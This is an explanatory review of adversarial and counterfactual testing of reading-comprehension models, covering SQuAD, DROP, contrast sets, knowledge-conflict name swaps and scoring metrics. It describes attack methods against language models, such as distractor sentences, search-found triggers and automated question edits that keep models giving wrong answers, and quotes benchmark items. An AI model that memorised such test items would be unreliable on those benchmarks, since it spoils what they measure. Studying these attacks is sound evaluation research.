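# Counterfactual and adversarial evaluation of machine reading comprehension models

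## Reading comprehension, its scores and the ways of changing an input

Machine reading comprehension is the task of answering a question from a passage supplied with it. Researchers usually measure it with a benchmark, a fixed collection of passages and questions with recorded answers, and count how often a model's answers match the recorded ones. In counterfactual and adversarial evaluation, the tester also changes the passage or the question, works out the correct answer for the changed version, and checks whether the model gives that answer. This matters because a model can score well on a benchmark for reasons that have little to do with reading. An ordinary test set rarely exposes this, since it comes from the same source as the training data.

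### Questions and answers

Each test item has a question, a passage (called the "context" in many papers) and an answer. The best-known datasets differ mainly in what counts as an answer.

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built *SQuAD* by paying online workers to write questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and highlight each answer in the text. Each of the 107,785 answers is therefore a span, an unbroken stretch of words from the passage. For example, a paragraph on weather comes with the question "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer "gravity". Later work mostly uses a lightly revised version, SQuAD 1.1.

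Every SQuAD 1.1 question has an answer in its passage, so a model has nothing to lose by guessing. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) added 53,775 unanswerable questions to create SQuAD 2.0. Each new question has a plausible but wrong answer in its passage. For example, one passage mentions a 1937 whaling treaty without naming it, then names the Bald Eagle Protection Act, and the question asks what the treaty was called. On unanswerable questions, abstaining scores 1 and any other response scores 0. The best system tested scored 85.8 F1 (a word-overlap score, defined below) on SQuAD 1.1 and 66.3 on SQuAD 2.0, where always abstaining would score 48.9.

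*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) contains about 113,000 questions whose evidence is spread over several paragraphs. Some are yes/no comparisons, such as "Are Iron Maiden and AC/DC from the same country?" The team preferred this form to "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" because a reader can answer the second question from one band's article alone. In the setting most later tests use, the model gets the two paragraphs it needs, shuffled among eight others that a search program retrieved.

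*DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019) is the usual source of numerical questions. Its 96,567 questions call for adding, subtracting, counting or sorting. One passage reports that a painting sold for $16.3 million, above its $12 million estimate, and the question asks for the difference. The answer, 4,300,000, does not appear in the text. BiDAF, an earlier model that can only pick out spans of the passage, answered "$16.3 million". Dua and colleagues ran BiDAF in the background while their workers wrote questions, and accepted only those it got wrong.

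### Scoring an answer

SQuAD introduced two scores that most later datasets kept. Exact match requires the predicted answer to be identical to a recorded one, ignoring punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit for shared words. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) uses a SQuAD question that asks which city Tesla moved to in 1880. The recorded answer is "Prague". A model that answers "city of Prague" scores 0 on exact match and 0.5 on F1, because its precision is 1/3 and its recall is 1.

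- Precision is the share of predicted words that are in the recorded answer: 1/3.
- Recall is the share of recorded words that the model produced: 1/1, or 1.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × (1/3) × 1 / (4/3) = 0.5.

This answer scores 0 on exact match. If a question has several recorded answers, the scorer keeps the highest F1 among them, then averages over all questions. Human answers to SQuAD reached only 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1, mostly because people differed in how much of a phrase they included. For example, one wrote "monsoon trough" and another wrote "movement of the monsoon trough", a pair with an F1 of 0.67.

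A wrong answer can also score too high because it shares words with the correct one. Under the SQuAD rule, "43 yards" gets an F1 of 0.5 when the correct answer is "44 yards", which makes no sense if the question was about the distance. DROP therefore sets F1 to 0 whenever the numbers differ.

Both scores assume a model that returns a short span, so they become unreliable for language models, which tend to write sentences. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, had eight open-weight models answer questions from four datasets and compared several ways of grading the answers with human verdicts. Exact match correlated with the human verdicts at 0.22 and F1 at 0.40. The best alternative, a language model that judged whether the answer meant the same as the recorded one, correlated at 0.85. On DROP, the model Mixtral 8x7B had an exact match of 0.1% and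 an F1 of 8.8%, while the judge accepted 60.6% of its answers. For example, "Two field goals between 25 and 40 yards were made" shares no word with the recorded answer "2".

The judge's correlation with human judgments fell to 0.35 on questions about someone's job, often because an answer listed more or fewer professions than the record did. The human check covered only 161 questions, with one annotator per answer. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of answers in list form, reports disagreements in both directions between overlap scores and the judge. The judge accepts "championship game" for "title game", which an overlap score misses, and rejects entries that share most of their words with the reference but have the wrong year.

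A simpler option is inclusion match, which counts a response as correct if it contains a recorded answer anywhere. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2025) uses it for chat models. Inclusion match doesn't penalize extra words, but it would also accept a wrong response that contains a recorded answer, such as "Tesla left Prague for Chicago". The choice of score matters for tests that change the input, because an edit that makes a model wordier can lower its F1 without any change in comprehension.

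### Two kinds of model

Most experiments in this area used encoder models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which researchers fine-tune (train further) on one dataset to mark where an answer starts and ends. In newer work, researchers mostly prompt a general language model such as GPT-4o or Llama with the passage, the question and an instruction, then read its response.

The difference matters for deciding whether an input is "off-distribution", meaning unlike the data a model was trained on or normally receives. For an encoder fine-tuned on SQuAD, the relevant training data is public and consists of encyclopedia paragraphs of at least 500 characters, each with a grammatical question that a paid worker wrote about it. The encoder was first trained on general text, but it learned to answer questions from this set. A string of gibberish in the middle of a paragraph is plainly unlike the data in that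 set.

People other than the developer usually can't run that check on a prompted language model. Its training text may include gibberish from broken web pages, and perhaps the benchmark itself. Wu and colleagues list such contamination as a possible flaw in their results. For these models, "off-distribution" often means only that an input is unusual in normal use.

### Shortcuts and two opposite faults

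A shortcut is a cue in a dataset that usually points to the right answer without the reasoning the question is meant to test. For example, a model asked when something happened can find the sentence that shares the most words with the question and return the date in it. This often works on encyclopedia paragraphs. In the original SQuAD paper, a simple statistical classifier built on matching words and grammatical patterns found the sentence containing the answer 79.3% of the time. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang attribute such shortcuts to the guarantee that the passage contains an answer, which lets a model choose the span most related to the question without checking that the passage supports it.

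Published evidence suggests that language models still rely on such shortcuts. *Simulating Human-Like Learning Dynamics with LLM-Empowered Agents* (2025) summarises 2024 work by Yuan and colleagues, who found language models relying on word overlap, negation words and position. *MRCEval* (2025), a reading benchmark, looked for items that six well-performing models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all got wrong. Such items were most common where the passage contradicted well-known facts, which the paper attributes to reliance on memory. All six models are now old, so the result is weak evidence about their successors.

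Shortcuts can produce two opposite faults. A model is oversensitive if its answer changes when it should not, and undersensitive (many papers say "overstable") if its answer stays the same when it should change. *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019) illustrates both with the question "Which city in America is the largest in 1790s?", whose answer is New York. Rewording "1790s" as "nineties of the 18th century" keeps the meaning but may lead a model to a wrong answer. Replacing "America" with "Canada" changes the meaning, but the two words have such similar numerical representations that a model may well still answer New York.

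A single average score over changed inputs doesn't show whether a model is oversensitive or overstable. *DuReader_robust* (2020), a Chinese dataset, has a separate test subset for each fault. Its baseline models came close to human performance on the ordinary test set, but their scores fell much more on the overstability questions than on the paraphrased questions, which test for oversensitivity.

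The distinction between oversensitivity and overstability is somewhat less clear for added sentences. If adding a sentence about another city makes a model change its answer from "Prague", the model looks oversensitive, because the answer should have stayed the same. But Jia and Liang class this as overstability because, on their account, the model fails to register the difference in meaning between a sentence that answers the question and one that only shares words with it.

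### Five ways of changing an input

In an invented example, the passage is "The ferry Marigold left Oban on Tuesday with forty passengers. The Juniper sailed from Mallaig two days later." The question is "Which port did the Marigold leave on Tuesday?" and the answer is Oban.

| Change | What the model receives | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual edit | "Ullapool" in place of "Oban" | Ullapool |
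| Distractor | An extra sentence: "The ferry Heron left Stranraer on Friday." | Oban |
| Trigger | An extra string: "why port because leave port Stranraer" | Oban |
| Deletion | The question cut down to "port?" | Unclear |
| Interpolation | Numbers halfway between a blank input and the original | Undefined |

A counterfactual edit can change the question instead of the passage. Replacing "Marigold" with "Juniper" and removing the day changes the answer to Mallaig. Replacing "leave" with "reach" makes the question unanswerable, and a model that still returns Oban is undersensitive. The distractor is an ordinary sentence that resembles the question but is irrelevant to it.

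Unlike a distractor, a trigger is found by a search program, which tries many word combinations until one pushes the model towards a chosen answer, here Stranraer, and is then inserted unchanged into many unrelated passages. (The string in the table is made up and would probably have no effect.) Deletion removes words instead of adding them. In input reduction, a common form of deletion, a program repeatedly removes the least important word for as long as the model's answer stays the same. If the question is reduced to "port?" and the model still answers Oban, it is confident about a question that no reader could identify, since the passage names two ports.

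Interpolation changes the numbers that represent an input rather than producing a new text. A model stores each word as a long list of numbers. If the list had only two numbers, and "Oban" were (0.8, −0.2) and a blank were (0, 0), the point halfway between them would be (0.4, −0.1). In general, an interpolated input is blank + α × (real − blank), with α running from 0 to 1. Almost none of these points corresponds to a word. Integrated gradients, a popular method for computing attributions (scores for how much each word contributed to a prediction), feeds the model a series of these points on the way from the blank input to the real one.

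### When a changed input is a fair test

Jia and Liang describe a tester's method as a function that takes a passage, question and answer and returns a changed passage, question and answer. The model's adversarial accuracy is its average F1 on the changed items. They set two conditions for this score to be meaningful. The changed item must be valid, meaning that a human would still judge the recorded answer correct for the new passage and question. It must also be "close" to the original, since otherwise the model may fail only because the tester has written a harder item. They offer no general measure of closeness, but their own method meets the condition by construction because it adds one sentence and changes nothing else. It cut the average F1 of sixteen models from 75% to 36%.

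Validity has to be checked by hand, and the checks usually find some invalid examples. When Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang inspected 100 of their unanswerable questions, they found that 7 had answers. Wu and colleagues replaced SQuAD passages with other versions from Wikipedia's edit history and collected 210 changed passages on which at least one model went from right to wrong. Human annotators judged 86% of these valid, so about thirty of the apparent failures should not count against the models.

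Counterfactual edits and distractors can meet both conditions if the tester is careful. Deletion often fails to meet them because it removes the question that the recorded answer belongs to. An interpolated input has no text for a human to read.

Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021), in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, generalize this point, writing that triggers, deletions and interpolated inputs all "violate assumptions about the input distribution". Hiding part of a question often leaves nonsense, and nobody has firm expectations of how a model should respond to it. Realistic counterfactuals, however, expose basic faults in a model's reasoning. In their lead example, a model answers "yes" when asked whether two films are both documentaries, and still answers "yes" after they change either film, or both, to a romance.

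Ye and colleagues' point about the input distribution is hard to dispute for the models they studied, RoBERTa fine-tuned on HotpotQA and on SQuAD. It applies less easily to a prompted language model whose training text nobody can inspect. An unusual input can also still be informative. If a model gives the same answer after nearly every word in the question is removed, it did not need those words to produce that answer. Ye and colleagues allow an exception for adversarial settings, where someone is trying to make the model fail, but give it little weight because many published attacks do not match what a real attacker could do.

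Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their own edits can be unrealistic too. One of the films in their example is about smoking, and they concede that a romance about smoking is unlikely. Writing suitable counterfactuals takes deep knowledge of what could plausibly be true, and which counterfactuals are realistic varies by domain. The distractors they borrow from Jia and Liang can be odder still. That method's worked example, before human editors fix the grammar, is "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Realism is therefore a matter of degree, and an edit can be strange enough to invite the same objection that Ye and colleagues raise against deletions.

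## Edits that change the correct answer

In 2020, two research groups built large tests out of counterfactual edits that change the correct answer. One group wrote the edits by hand, without looking at how models responded. The other wrote a program that searched for edits that a particular model would answer incorrectly.

### Contrast sets

DROP contains some simple shortcuts. The most common answer to its "How many" questions is 2, and questions about the order of events usually follow the order of the paragraph. Collecting more questions in the same way would reproduce these patterns. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) therefore proposed, in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, that the people who built a dataset rewrite some of its test examples by hand. They did this for ten datasets, five of which test reading comprehension. An original example and its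 rewritten versions form a contrast set.

One of their edits changes a question from BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions that people had typed into Google. The passage describes the White House as the home of every US president since John Adams in 1800. The edit changes the question from "Does the president live in the White House?" to "Did George Washington live in the White House?", which changes the answer from yes to no. A model that answers yes to anything connecting a president with the White House gets only the original question right. The edit isn't perfect, since a reader has to know that Washington came before Adams, which the passage doesn't include.

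An edit can also change the passage. In one DROP passage, Spain regains Bahia and Breda in the spring of 1625 and drives the English back from Cadiz in the autumn. The edited version moves the fighting at Cadiz to the previous winter, which reverses the order of events.

Gardner and colleagues want experts to write the edits, ideally the people who built the dataset, because they know which abilities it should test. The writers first list those abilities and then edit examples to target each one. They shouldn't run a model on their edits as they go, because they would start tailoring the edits to that model's quirks. Jia and Liang's distractors, by contrast, don't change the correct answer and are designed to make a model fail.

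Formally, the local decision boundary around an example x is the set {(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}, where d is a distance between inputs, ε is a small threshold, and y′ is the correct answer for x′. A contrast set is any sample from that set, normally one in which y′ differs from the original answer. A model passes a contrast set only if it answers every member correctly, and contrast consistency is the share of sets it passes. In practice nobody computes d. The experts decide what counts as a small change, so ε depends on their judgment and probably varies between datasets.

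### What the first contrast sets found

For each dataset, Gardner and colleagues trained a model that was at or near the best of its time. Quoref tests whether a model can work out who or what a phrase refers to. ROPES tests whether a model can apply a background passage to a new situation, and MC-TACO mostly tests common sense, such as knowing how long a storm lasts.

| Dataset (score) | Model, original | Model, edited | Consistency | Humans, original → edited |
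|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (F1) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 | not tested |
| Quoref (F1) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 → 88.4 |
| ROPES (exact match) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0 → 73.0 |
| BoolQ (accuracy) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 | not tested |
| MC-TACO (exact match) | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 | not tested |

The human scores come from team members who had not written the edits they answered. They help check whether the model's scores dropped because the edited questions were harder or contained mistakes. On ROPES, this seems to explain little of the drop, since people lost 3 points while the model lost 15. On Quoref, people lost nearly half as much as the model, so harder or flawed questions probably explain some of its drop.

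Of the five datasets, DROP has the largest fall in score and no human comparison. Some of its edits make a question harder by adding a step. One original question asks how much more a Basquiat painting fetched in 2007 than in 2008, and the edited version compares a 2016 sale with the other two combined. But when Gardner and colleagues sorted 100 of the DROP edits by type, the model did best on this kind, with an F1 of 67.5. It scored 53.2 when the edit reversed a meaning, such as "shortest" to "longest", and 47.3 when the edit changed the order of events. Reordering lowered the score most, though it adds no work for a reader. There were only 25 reordering edits, so that score is imprecise, but extra difficulty doesn't look like the main explanation for the fall.

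### Reading a consistency score

Consistency figures are easy to misread, because a model can have low consistency without using any shortcut. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and its mistakes are independent. It will get every question right in 81% of sets of two, 66% of sets of four (0.9⁴ = 0.656) and 53% of sets of six. Set sizes also vary a lot between datasets. ROPES has one edit for each original, while BoolQ has nearly five.

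The score can be compared with a × b, the share of pairs a model would pass if its mistakes on the two versions were independent, where a and b are its accuracies on each version. If the model passes fewer pairs than this, it is more likely to get one version wrong when it gets the other right, as happens when a model gives the same answer to both. If it passes more, its mistakes are concentrated on the same difficult items.

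If the model's mistakes on ROPES were independent, its consistency would be 0.477 × 0.325, or 15.5%. Its actual consistency was 17.6%, so this low figure adds almost no information beyond the two accuracies. On BoolQ, the same calculation gives roughly 17%, but actual consistency was 59%, so the mistakes were heavily concentrated in the same sets. The calculation treats all BoolQ sets as the same size, but the gap is far too large for that to matter. On both datasets, the drop in accuracy from original to edited questions is better evidence of a shortcut.

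*Lost with a Map* (2026) found the opposite pattern in a related task, which tests language models on pairs of conversations that differ in which value currently holds. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model chose the right value in 43.4% of the items but got both items right in only 2.7% of the pairs. If its mistakes had been independent, it would have got both right in 19% of the pairs. This gap is hard to explain unless the model often picked the same value in both conversations.

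### Searching for questions the model misreads

Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, use the model being tested to choose the edits. Their program alters a question so that the passage no longer answers it, and searches for an altered version to which the model still gives its original answer.

Gardner and colleagues pointed out that edits that change the correct answer are hard to automate, because the program usually has to work out the new answer, which requires it to be able to do the task already. Changing a question so that it has no answer avoids this problem, because there is no new answer to work out.

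The search goes as follows:

1. Take a question and the model's answer to it. Skip the question if the model abstains.
2. Replace one word with another of the same part of speech, or one name with another of the same type. For example, "Who patronized the monks in Italy?" becomes "Who betrayed the monks in Italy?" or "Who patronized the monks in Las Vegas?"
3. Try up to η random replacements and check how probable the model considers its original answer each time.
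4. Stop and record a success if that probability is higher than it was for the original question. Otherwise keep the five best versions and change something else, for up to ρ rounds.

The last step requires P(ŷ | x′) > P(ŷ | x), where ŷ is the model's original answer. This is stricter than necessary, since a model that kept its answer with slightly less confidence would be just as wrong.

In one case, a large BERT model trained on SQuAD 2.0 correctly answers the question "What was Fort Caroline renamed to after the Spanish attack?" with "San Mateo", at 98% probability. When the program replaces "Fort Caroline" with "Robert Oppenheimer", the model still answers "San Mateo", at 99% probability.

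On SQuAD 2.0, replacing a single word with another of the same part of speech succeeded on more than 60% of questions with 32 candidate replacements. A larger search raised this to 95%. Swapping names succeeded on 54.7% of questions with up to 256 replacements per step. On NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, name swaps succeeded on 37.3% of questions against a smaller BERT model.

These figures need a discount, because some of the altered questions are broken. Welbl and colleagues inspected 100 successes of each type:

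| | Part-of-speech swaps | Name swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Valid (new answer or none) | 51% | 84% |
| Ungrammatical | 10% | 6% |
| Makes no sense ("Who built the monks?") | 24% | 5% |
| Answer unchanged | 15% | 5% |

If those shares hold throughout, valid attacks exist for at least 48% of questions with part-of-speech swaps (0.95 × 0.51) and 46% with name swaps (0.547 × 0.84), so most of the difference in raw success rates disappears. "Valid" is also applied loosely here. It includes a question nobody would ask, about what percentage of Victorians are "Girlish" (originally "Christian"), because the passage doesn't answer it.

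Welbl and colleagues report a negative correlation between vulnerability to these attacks and performance on ordinary questions. Exact match was 56.4% on questions where an attack succeeded, compared with 73.0% on the whole evaluation set. This comparison is a bit loose because the whole set includes questions on which the model abstained, which the attack skipped. RoBERTa, a stronger model than BERT, was vulnerable on 34.5% of questions, compared with 54.7% for BERT. BERT was also vulnerable on 90.7% of the questions where RoBERTa was, so the weakness seems to depend partly on the questions and not just on one model.

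### Training on edited examples

As a remedy, Welbl and colleagues added altered questions, marked as unanswerable, to the training data. They tested random alterations and alterations found by the search. On SQuAD 2.0, the success rate of name swaps fell from 54.7% to 18.9% with random alterations and to 28.3% with those found by the search. On NewsQA, it fell from 37.3% to 20.8% and 29.1%, respectively. The protection also held against names that the program had not used in training.

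Overall F1 on SQuAD 2.0 stayed at about 76.5, but with random alterations, F1 on answerable questions fell from 77.1 to 72.2 while the score on unanswerable ones rose from 76.0 to 80.7. Some of the gain may just come from the model abstaining more often.

Another of their experiments suggests that altered questions do more than teach a model to abstain. They trained a model on passages that each contained a single candidate of the right type, such as one number for a "How many" question, so that the model could ignore the rest of the question. Then they tested it on passages with several candidates. Adding altered questions to the training data raised F1 on numerical questions from 48.0 to 58.9. These questions all had answers, so abstaining couldn't have helped. A model trained on unbiased data reached 80.5, so most of the gap remained.

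Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2024), in *Investigating a Benchmark for Training-set free Evaluation of Linguistic Capabilities*, show how badly this kind of training can mislead a tester. They generated pairs of football reports from templates, with the two reports in each pair differing by a word or two. For example, adding "almost" before "scored" in "She scored a goal from 25 metres away" means the sentence no longer describes a goal. Their main score takes the pairs where a model answers the original correctly and measures how often it also answers the edited version correctly. This removes the mistakes a model makes only because football reports are unfamiliar.

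A RoBERTa model trained on SQuAD scored 11% on this measure. With 1,000 altered examples added to its training data, it scored 92%, and its F1 on SQuAD didn't fall. But models trained on a mix of original and altered examples had learned to skip any sentence containing a word like "almost", instead of learning what the word means. When Schlegel and colleagues moved the word, as in "She scored a goal from almost 25 metres away", which does describe a goal, these models got 0.03% of the examples right.

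A high score on a contrast set means much less if the model has trained on edits of the same kind. Gardner and colleagues and Schlegel and colleagues both warn that, even without such training, these tests have only negative predictive power, meaning they can show that a model lacks an ability but not that it has one.

### Hand-written and generated edits

Experts can write these edits quickly. Three people wrote and checked the 947 DROP edits in about 16 hours, or about one minute each. The 974 ROPES edits took about 65 hours. Finding people with the right expertise is probably harder, and the Wikipedia passages in DROP are much easier to edit than medical records would be.

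Programs can produce far more examples than people can. Templates like those of Schlegel and colleagues generate passages with known answers, and on automatic measures of cohesion their passages came fairly close to human football reports. But the passages are more repetitive, and templates only cover phenomena that someone can reduce to a rule. Language models can edit more freely, but generators from 2020 onwards mostly accept any small change that alters the answer, so a tester can't easily use them to test one particular ability.

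In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) asked GPT-4 Turbo to make targeted edits to passages and questions from DROP and CondaQA. CondaQA tests negation and comes with three human edits of each passage. One rewords the negation, one removes it, and one changes what it applies to. For example, in one passage a man loses nearly everything in a fire except a guitar and a car, and in the edited version he keeps only the car. The question is whether he could use his guitar after the fire.

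Getting usable edits took a lot of prompting, and one author checked 926 edits by hand. In the final samples, 98% of the edits that removed a negation and 89% of those that changed a negation's target were valid. In one check, only 53% of the edits that added a step to a DROP question were valid.

Sixteen language researchers then compared human and generated edits without knowing which was which. They often preferred the generated ones, which followed the guidelines more closely. When human edits changed the target of a negation, the researchers judged only 61% of them valid, so expert-designed datasets also contain flawed examples.

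Four of the five models tested scored higher overall on the generated material. On DROP, o3-mini (a small reasoning model from OpenAI) got both the original question and its edited version right in 60% of human-written pairs and 76% of generated ones. For GPT-4o, the figures were 34% and 60%. Llama 3.3 was the exception on CondaQA, where it passed the most human-written sets of any model but the fewest generated ones.

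These samples are small, with around 50 items in each comparison. Gill and colleagues also dropped generated questions on which fewer than two of three annotators agreed, which may have removed some of the harder questions.

A study of grammar tests suggests that filtering can miss doubtful labels, especially when a language model is the filter. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, used pairs of sentences labeled as one acceptable and one unacceptable. For some pairs, at most half of the human judges had agreed with the label. When three recent language models chose the better sentence in each English pair, they caught only 9% to 20% of these doubtful labels, while a single human judge caught 47%. There were only 19 such pairs, so the exact rates are uncertain.

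The models' false alarms matter more. Across the English and Quebec French tests, ten smaller language models scored 18.9 points lower on good pairs that the main filter had flagged than on good pairs it had accepted. Deleting everything it flagged raised their scores by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number of random pairs did not change them. This study did not show the same effect for reading comprehension, but a test builder who uses one language model to clean a test for another runs the same risk.

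Hand-written edits are biased toward what their writers thought of. Gardner and colleagues admit that experts can't foresee every gap, and that sets written long after a dataset's release, as all of theirs were, may reflect what its authors already know about existing models. Experts also sometimes write awkward sentences. One ROPES edit has two people "exchange the sugar to each other." Another ROPES edit raises a separate problem, which the next section covers. It makes a plant hormone stop growth instead of causing it, so the passage contradicts what a model may remember from training.

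### Have the gaps closed?

Gill and colleagues also ran two models of the time on the full human-written sets:

| | Humans | o3-mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, original questions (F1) | 96.4 | 84.3 | 70.9 |
| DROP, consistency | not tested | 53.5 | 35.5 |
| CondaQA, original questions (accuracy) | 91.9 | 72.4 | 78.8 |
| CondaQA, all four passages right | 81.6 | 45.9 | 48.5 |
| The same, in separate chats | 81.6 | 40.3 | 36.2 |

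On DROP, o3-mini's 53.5% is well above the 39.0% from 2020, while Llama 3.3 is slightly below the old figure. The older model had the advantage of being trained on DROP. On CondaQA, both models passed more sets than would be expected if their mistakes were independent, so these scores don't show that they gave the same answer every time. People still did far better. The last row is probably more realistic, because a normal user supplies only one version, while a model that sees all four in one chat can compare them.

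More recent evidence comes from Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*. They kept each question fixed and edited the passage so that it no longer contained the answer. Part of their test uses SQuAD passages, from which a language model removed or blurred the key information. Two postgraduates checked the results and kept 762 of 1,000. The prompt told each model to rely only on the passage and to say "I don't know" if the answer wasn't there. These are the results on the SQuAD part for some of the newer open-weight models:

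| Model | Right on the full passage | Abstained on the edited passage | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.1% | 80.1% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, thinking | 90.3% | 81.9% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, not thinking | 94.4% | 73.8% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, thinking | 95.8% | 45.5% | 44.1% |

Multiplying the first two columns gives the third to within half a percentage point in every row, as expected if mistakes were independent. The lower joint scores therefore give little support to Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that good performance on single passages may not carry over to pairs.

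The second column shows the main finding, which is that these models often give an answer when the passage doesn't contain one, though they can nearly always find one that is there. Of the 39 models and settings tested, 35 answered when they should have abstained more often than they abstained when they should have answered. Welbl and colleagues found the same fault in BERT, but the rates aren't comparable, because their program searched for an edit to each question that would expose the fault, while Zhang and colleagues made one edit per passage. Some of the unsupported answers were correct, which suggests that the models had remembered them.

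Letting a model reason at length before answering doesn't reliably improve abstention. It made Qwen3.6 27B much worse at abstaining and Qwen3.5 9B better. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training that rewards correct answers and treats abstention as a mistake may teach models to guess.

Training on matched pairs raised the share of SQuAD pairs that Llama 3.1 8B got completely right from 39.5% to 75.3%. But when the answerable training examples came from multi-step questions and the unanswerable ones from SQuAD, the model learned to abstain on SQuAD. Its accuracy on full SQuAD passages fell from 73% before training to 32%. As with "almost", the model had learned to use a cue that separated answerable from unanswerable training examples, without looking for the answer.

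The gap has therefore narrowed for finding answers but remains wide for noticing that an edit has removed the answer, at least in open-weight models up to early 2026. Neither paper tests the largest closed models of 2026, so it is still unclear whether they show the same pattern.

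## Passages that contradict what the model remembers

Changing the answer in a passage often makes the passage false, as in the ROPES edit about a plant hormone. A model can then be right about real plants only by ignoring the passage. This contradiction between a passage and what the model learned in training is called a knowledge conflict.

Testers alter passages to contradict what a language model remembers because the model can otherwise answer many reading questions from memory. Its training text usually includes Wikipedia, which is also the source of many benchmark passages. If the question is who the United States fought in the First World War, a model can answer "Germany" from the passage or from memory and get the same score. But if the tester replaces Germany with another country throughout the passage and the model still answers "Germany", the answer can't have come from the passage.

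### Swapping one name for another

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, wrote a program that makes these swaps automatically:

1. Take a question, its passage and its answer. Skip it unless the answer is a person, place, organization, date or number.
2. Pick another answer of the same type at random from the same dataset.
3. Replace the old answer with the new one everywhere in the passage.

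In their example, the passage states that the United States declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917, and the program changes "Germany" to "Taiwan". The question is still "Who did US fight in world war 1?" There are three possible outcomes:

- The model answers "Taiwan", which suggests that it used the passage.
- The model answers "Germany", which it must have remembered.
- The model answers something else, such as "Japan".

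The third outcome is harder to interpret. Longpre and colleagues read 40 such answers and found that the model had made up nearly half of them. For example, when a passage was altered to say that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile" instead of "The Crazy Chicken", the model answered "the oiled bird". About a third of the answers either reworded the old or new answer, such as "Amsterdam" for "New Amsterdam", or were correct in a way the dataset hadn't recorded.

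Their measure of reliance on memory, the memorization ratio, uses only the first two outcomes:

M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of questions on which the model gives the original answer, and p_s is the share on which it gives the substitute. If a model gives the substitute on 50 questions out of 100, the original on 20 and something else on 30, the ratio is 20/70, or 29%. A model that gave the substitute on 5, the original on 2 and something else on 93 would also get 29%, so readers need the raw shares as well as the ratio.

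Another weakness of the ratio is that it can be low because the model never knew the original answers. Longpre and colleagues count only questions that the model answered correctly with the unaltered passage, but a model can do that by reading, without having known the answer beforehand. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that the lowest ratios include questions where the model may never have known the original answer. Some later tests address this by first asking each question without a passage.

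### What made the 2021 models rely on memory

The main experiments used T5, a model that generates its answers, fine-tuned on Natural Questions, which pairs real Google searches with Wikipedia passages. At best, T5 gave the substitute answer on little more than half of the altered questions. A version fine-tuned on NewsQA did worse, returning the original answer up to 75% of the time.

These are the memorization ratios for the Natural Questions model, before and after Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to its training data:

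| Test questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, used in training | 29.5% | 2.6% |
| Natural Questions, new, but answer appeared in training | 27.1% | 1.9% |
| Natural Questions, new, and answer did not appear in training | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| NewsQA | 9.3% | 0.6% |

The third row suggests that T5 was mostly repeating answers from its fine-tuning data, and only rarely facts from its pretraining. A prompted language model hasn't been fine-tuned on the test's dataset, so we can't infer much from these rates about how often it would ignore a passage.

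On questions whose answers had appeared in training, the ratio rose from under 15% for the 60-million-parameter version of T5 to at least 50% for the 11-billion-parameter version. During training, a search program supplied one passage per question. Longpre and colleagues also tried worse passages, chosen from further down the search ranking. The less often the training passages contained the answer, the more the finished model ignored altered passages. This makes sense, because a model can memorize an answer that is missing from the passage but can't learn to find it there.

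*Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found much less memorization in a model that was trained with many passages per question. Its memorization ratio was below 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA. The high ratios reported in 2021 therefore seem to be due in large part to training with a single, often unhelpful passage.

Models that can only mark a span of the passage almost never returned the original answer, because the swap had removed it. But on at least 15% of the questions it had answered correctly before the swap, the RoBERTa version marked a span that was neither the original answer nor its replacement. The program that made the swaps may have caused some of these errors. Human annotators found 84% of the swapped passages fluent, compared with 98% of the originals, and they picked out the expected answer 82% of the time, compared with 91% for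 the originals.

### Passages written around a false answer

Swapping a name can make a passage contradict itself. If Taiwan replaces Germany in an article on the First World War, the article may still mention the Kaiser. Later testers therefore had language models write or rewrite whole passages to support a false answer.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two results to argue that a passage's coherence makes a large difference to whether models follow it. Models kept to the remembered answer 47% of the time in Longpre and colleagues' name swaps, but followed the passage 96% of the time in a 2024 study by Xie and colleagues, which used fluent passages. The comparison is weak because the 47% comes from a fine-tuned T5 and the 96% from large language models. Longpre and colleagues' rates also vary too much between datasets for 47% to represent them all.

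Comparisons within the 2021 experiments provide some better evidence, because the model stayed the same. When the program replaced a date or number with a name, which makes nonsense of most sentences, T5 gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions. It was also more likely to answer with a substituted name if the person was famous than if they were obscure. Plausibility therefore seems to matter, but these swaps tested how well a word fitted its sentence, not whether the whole passage was coherent.

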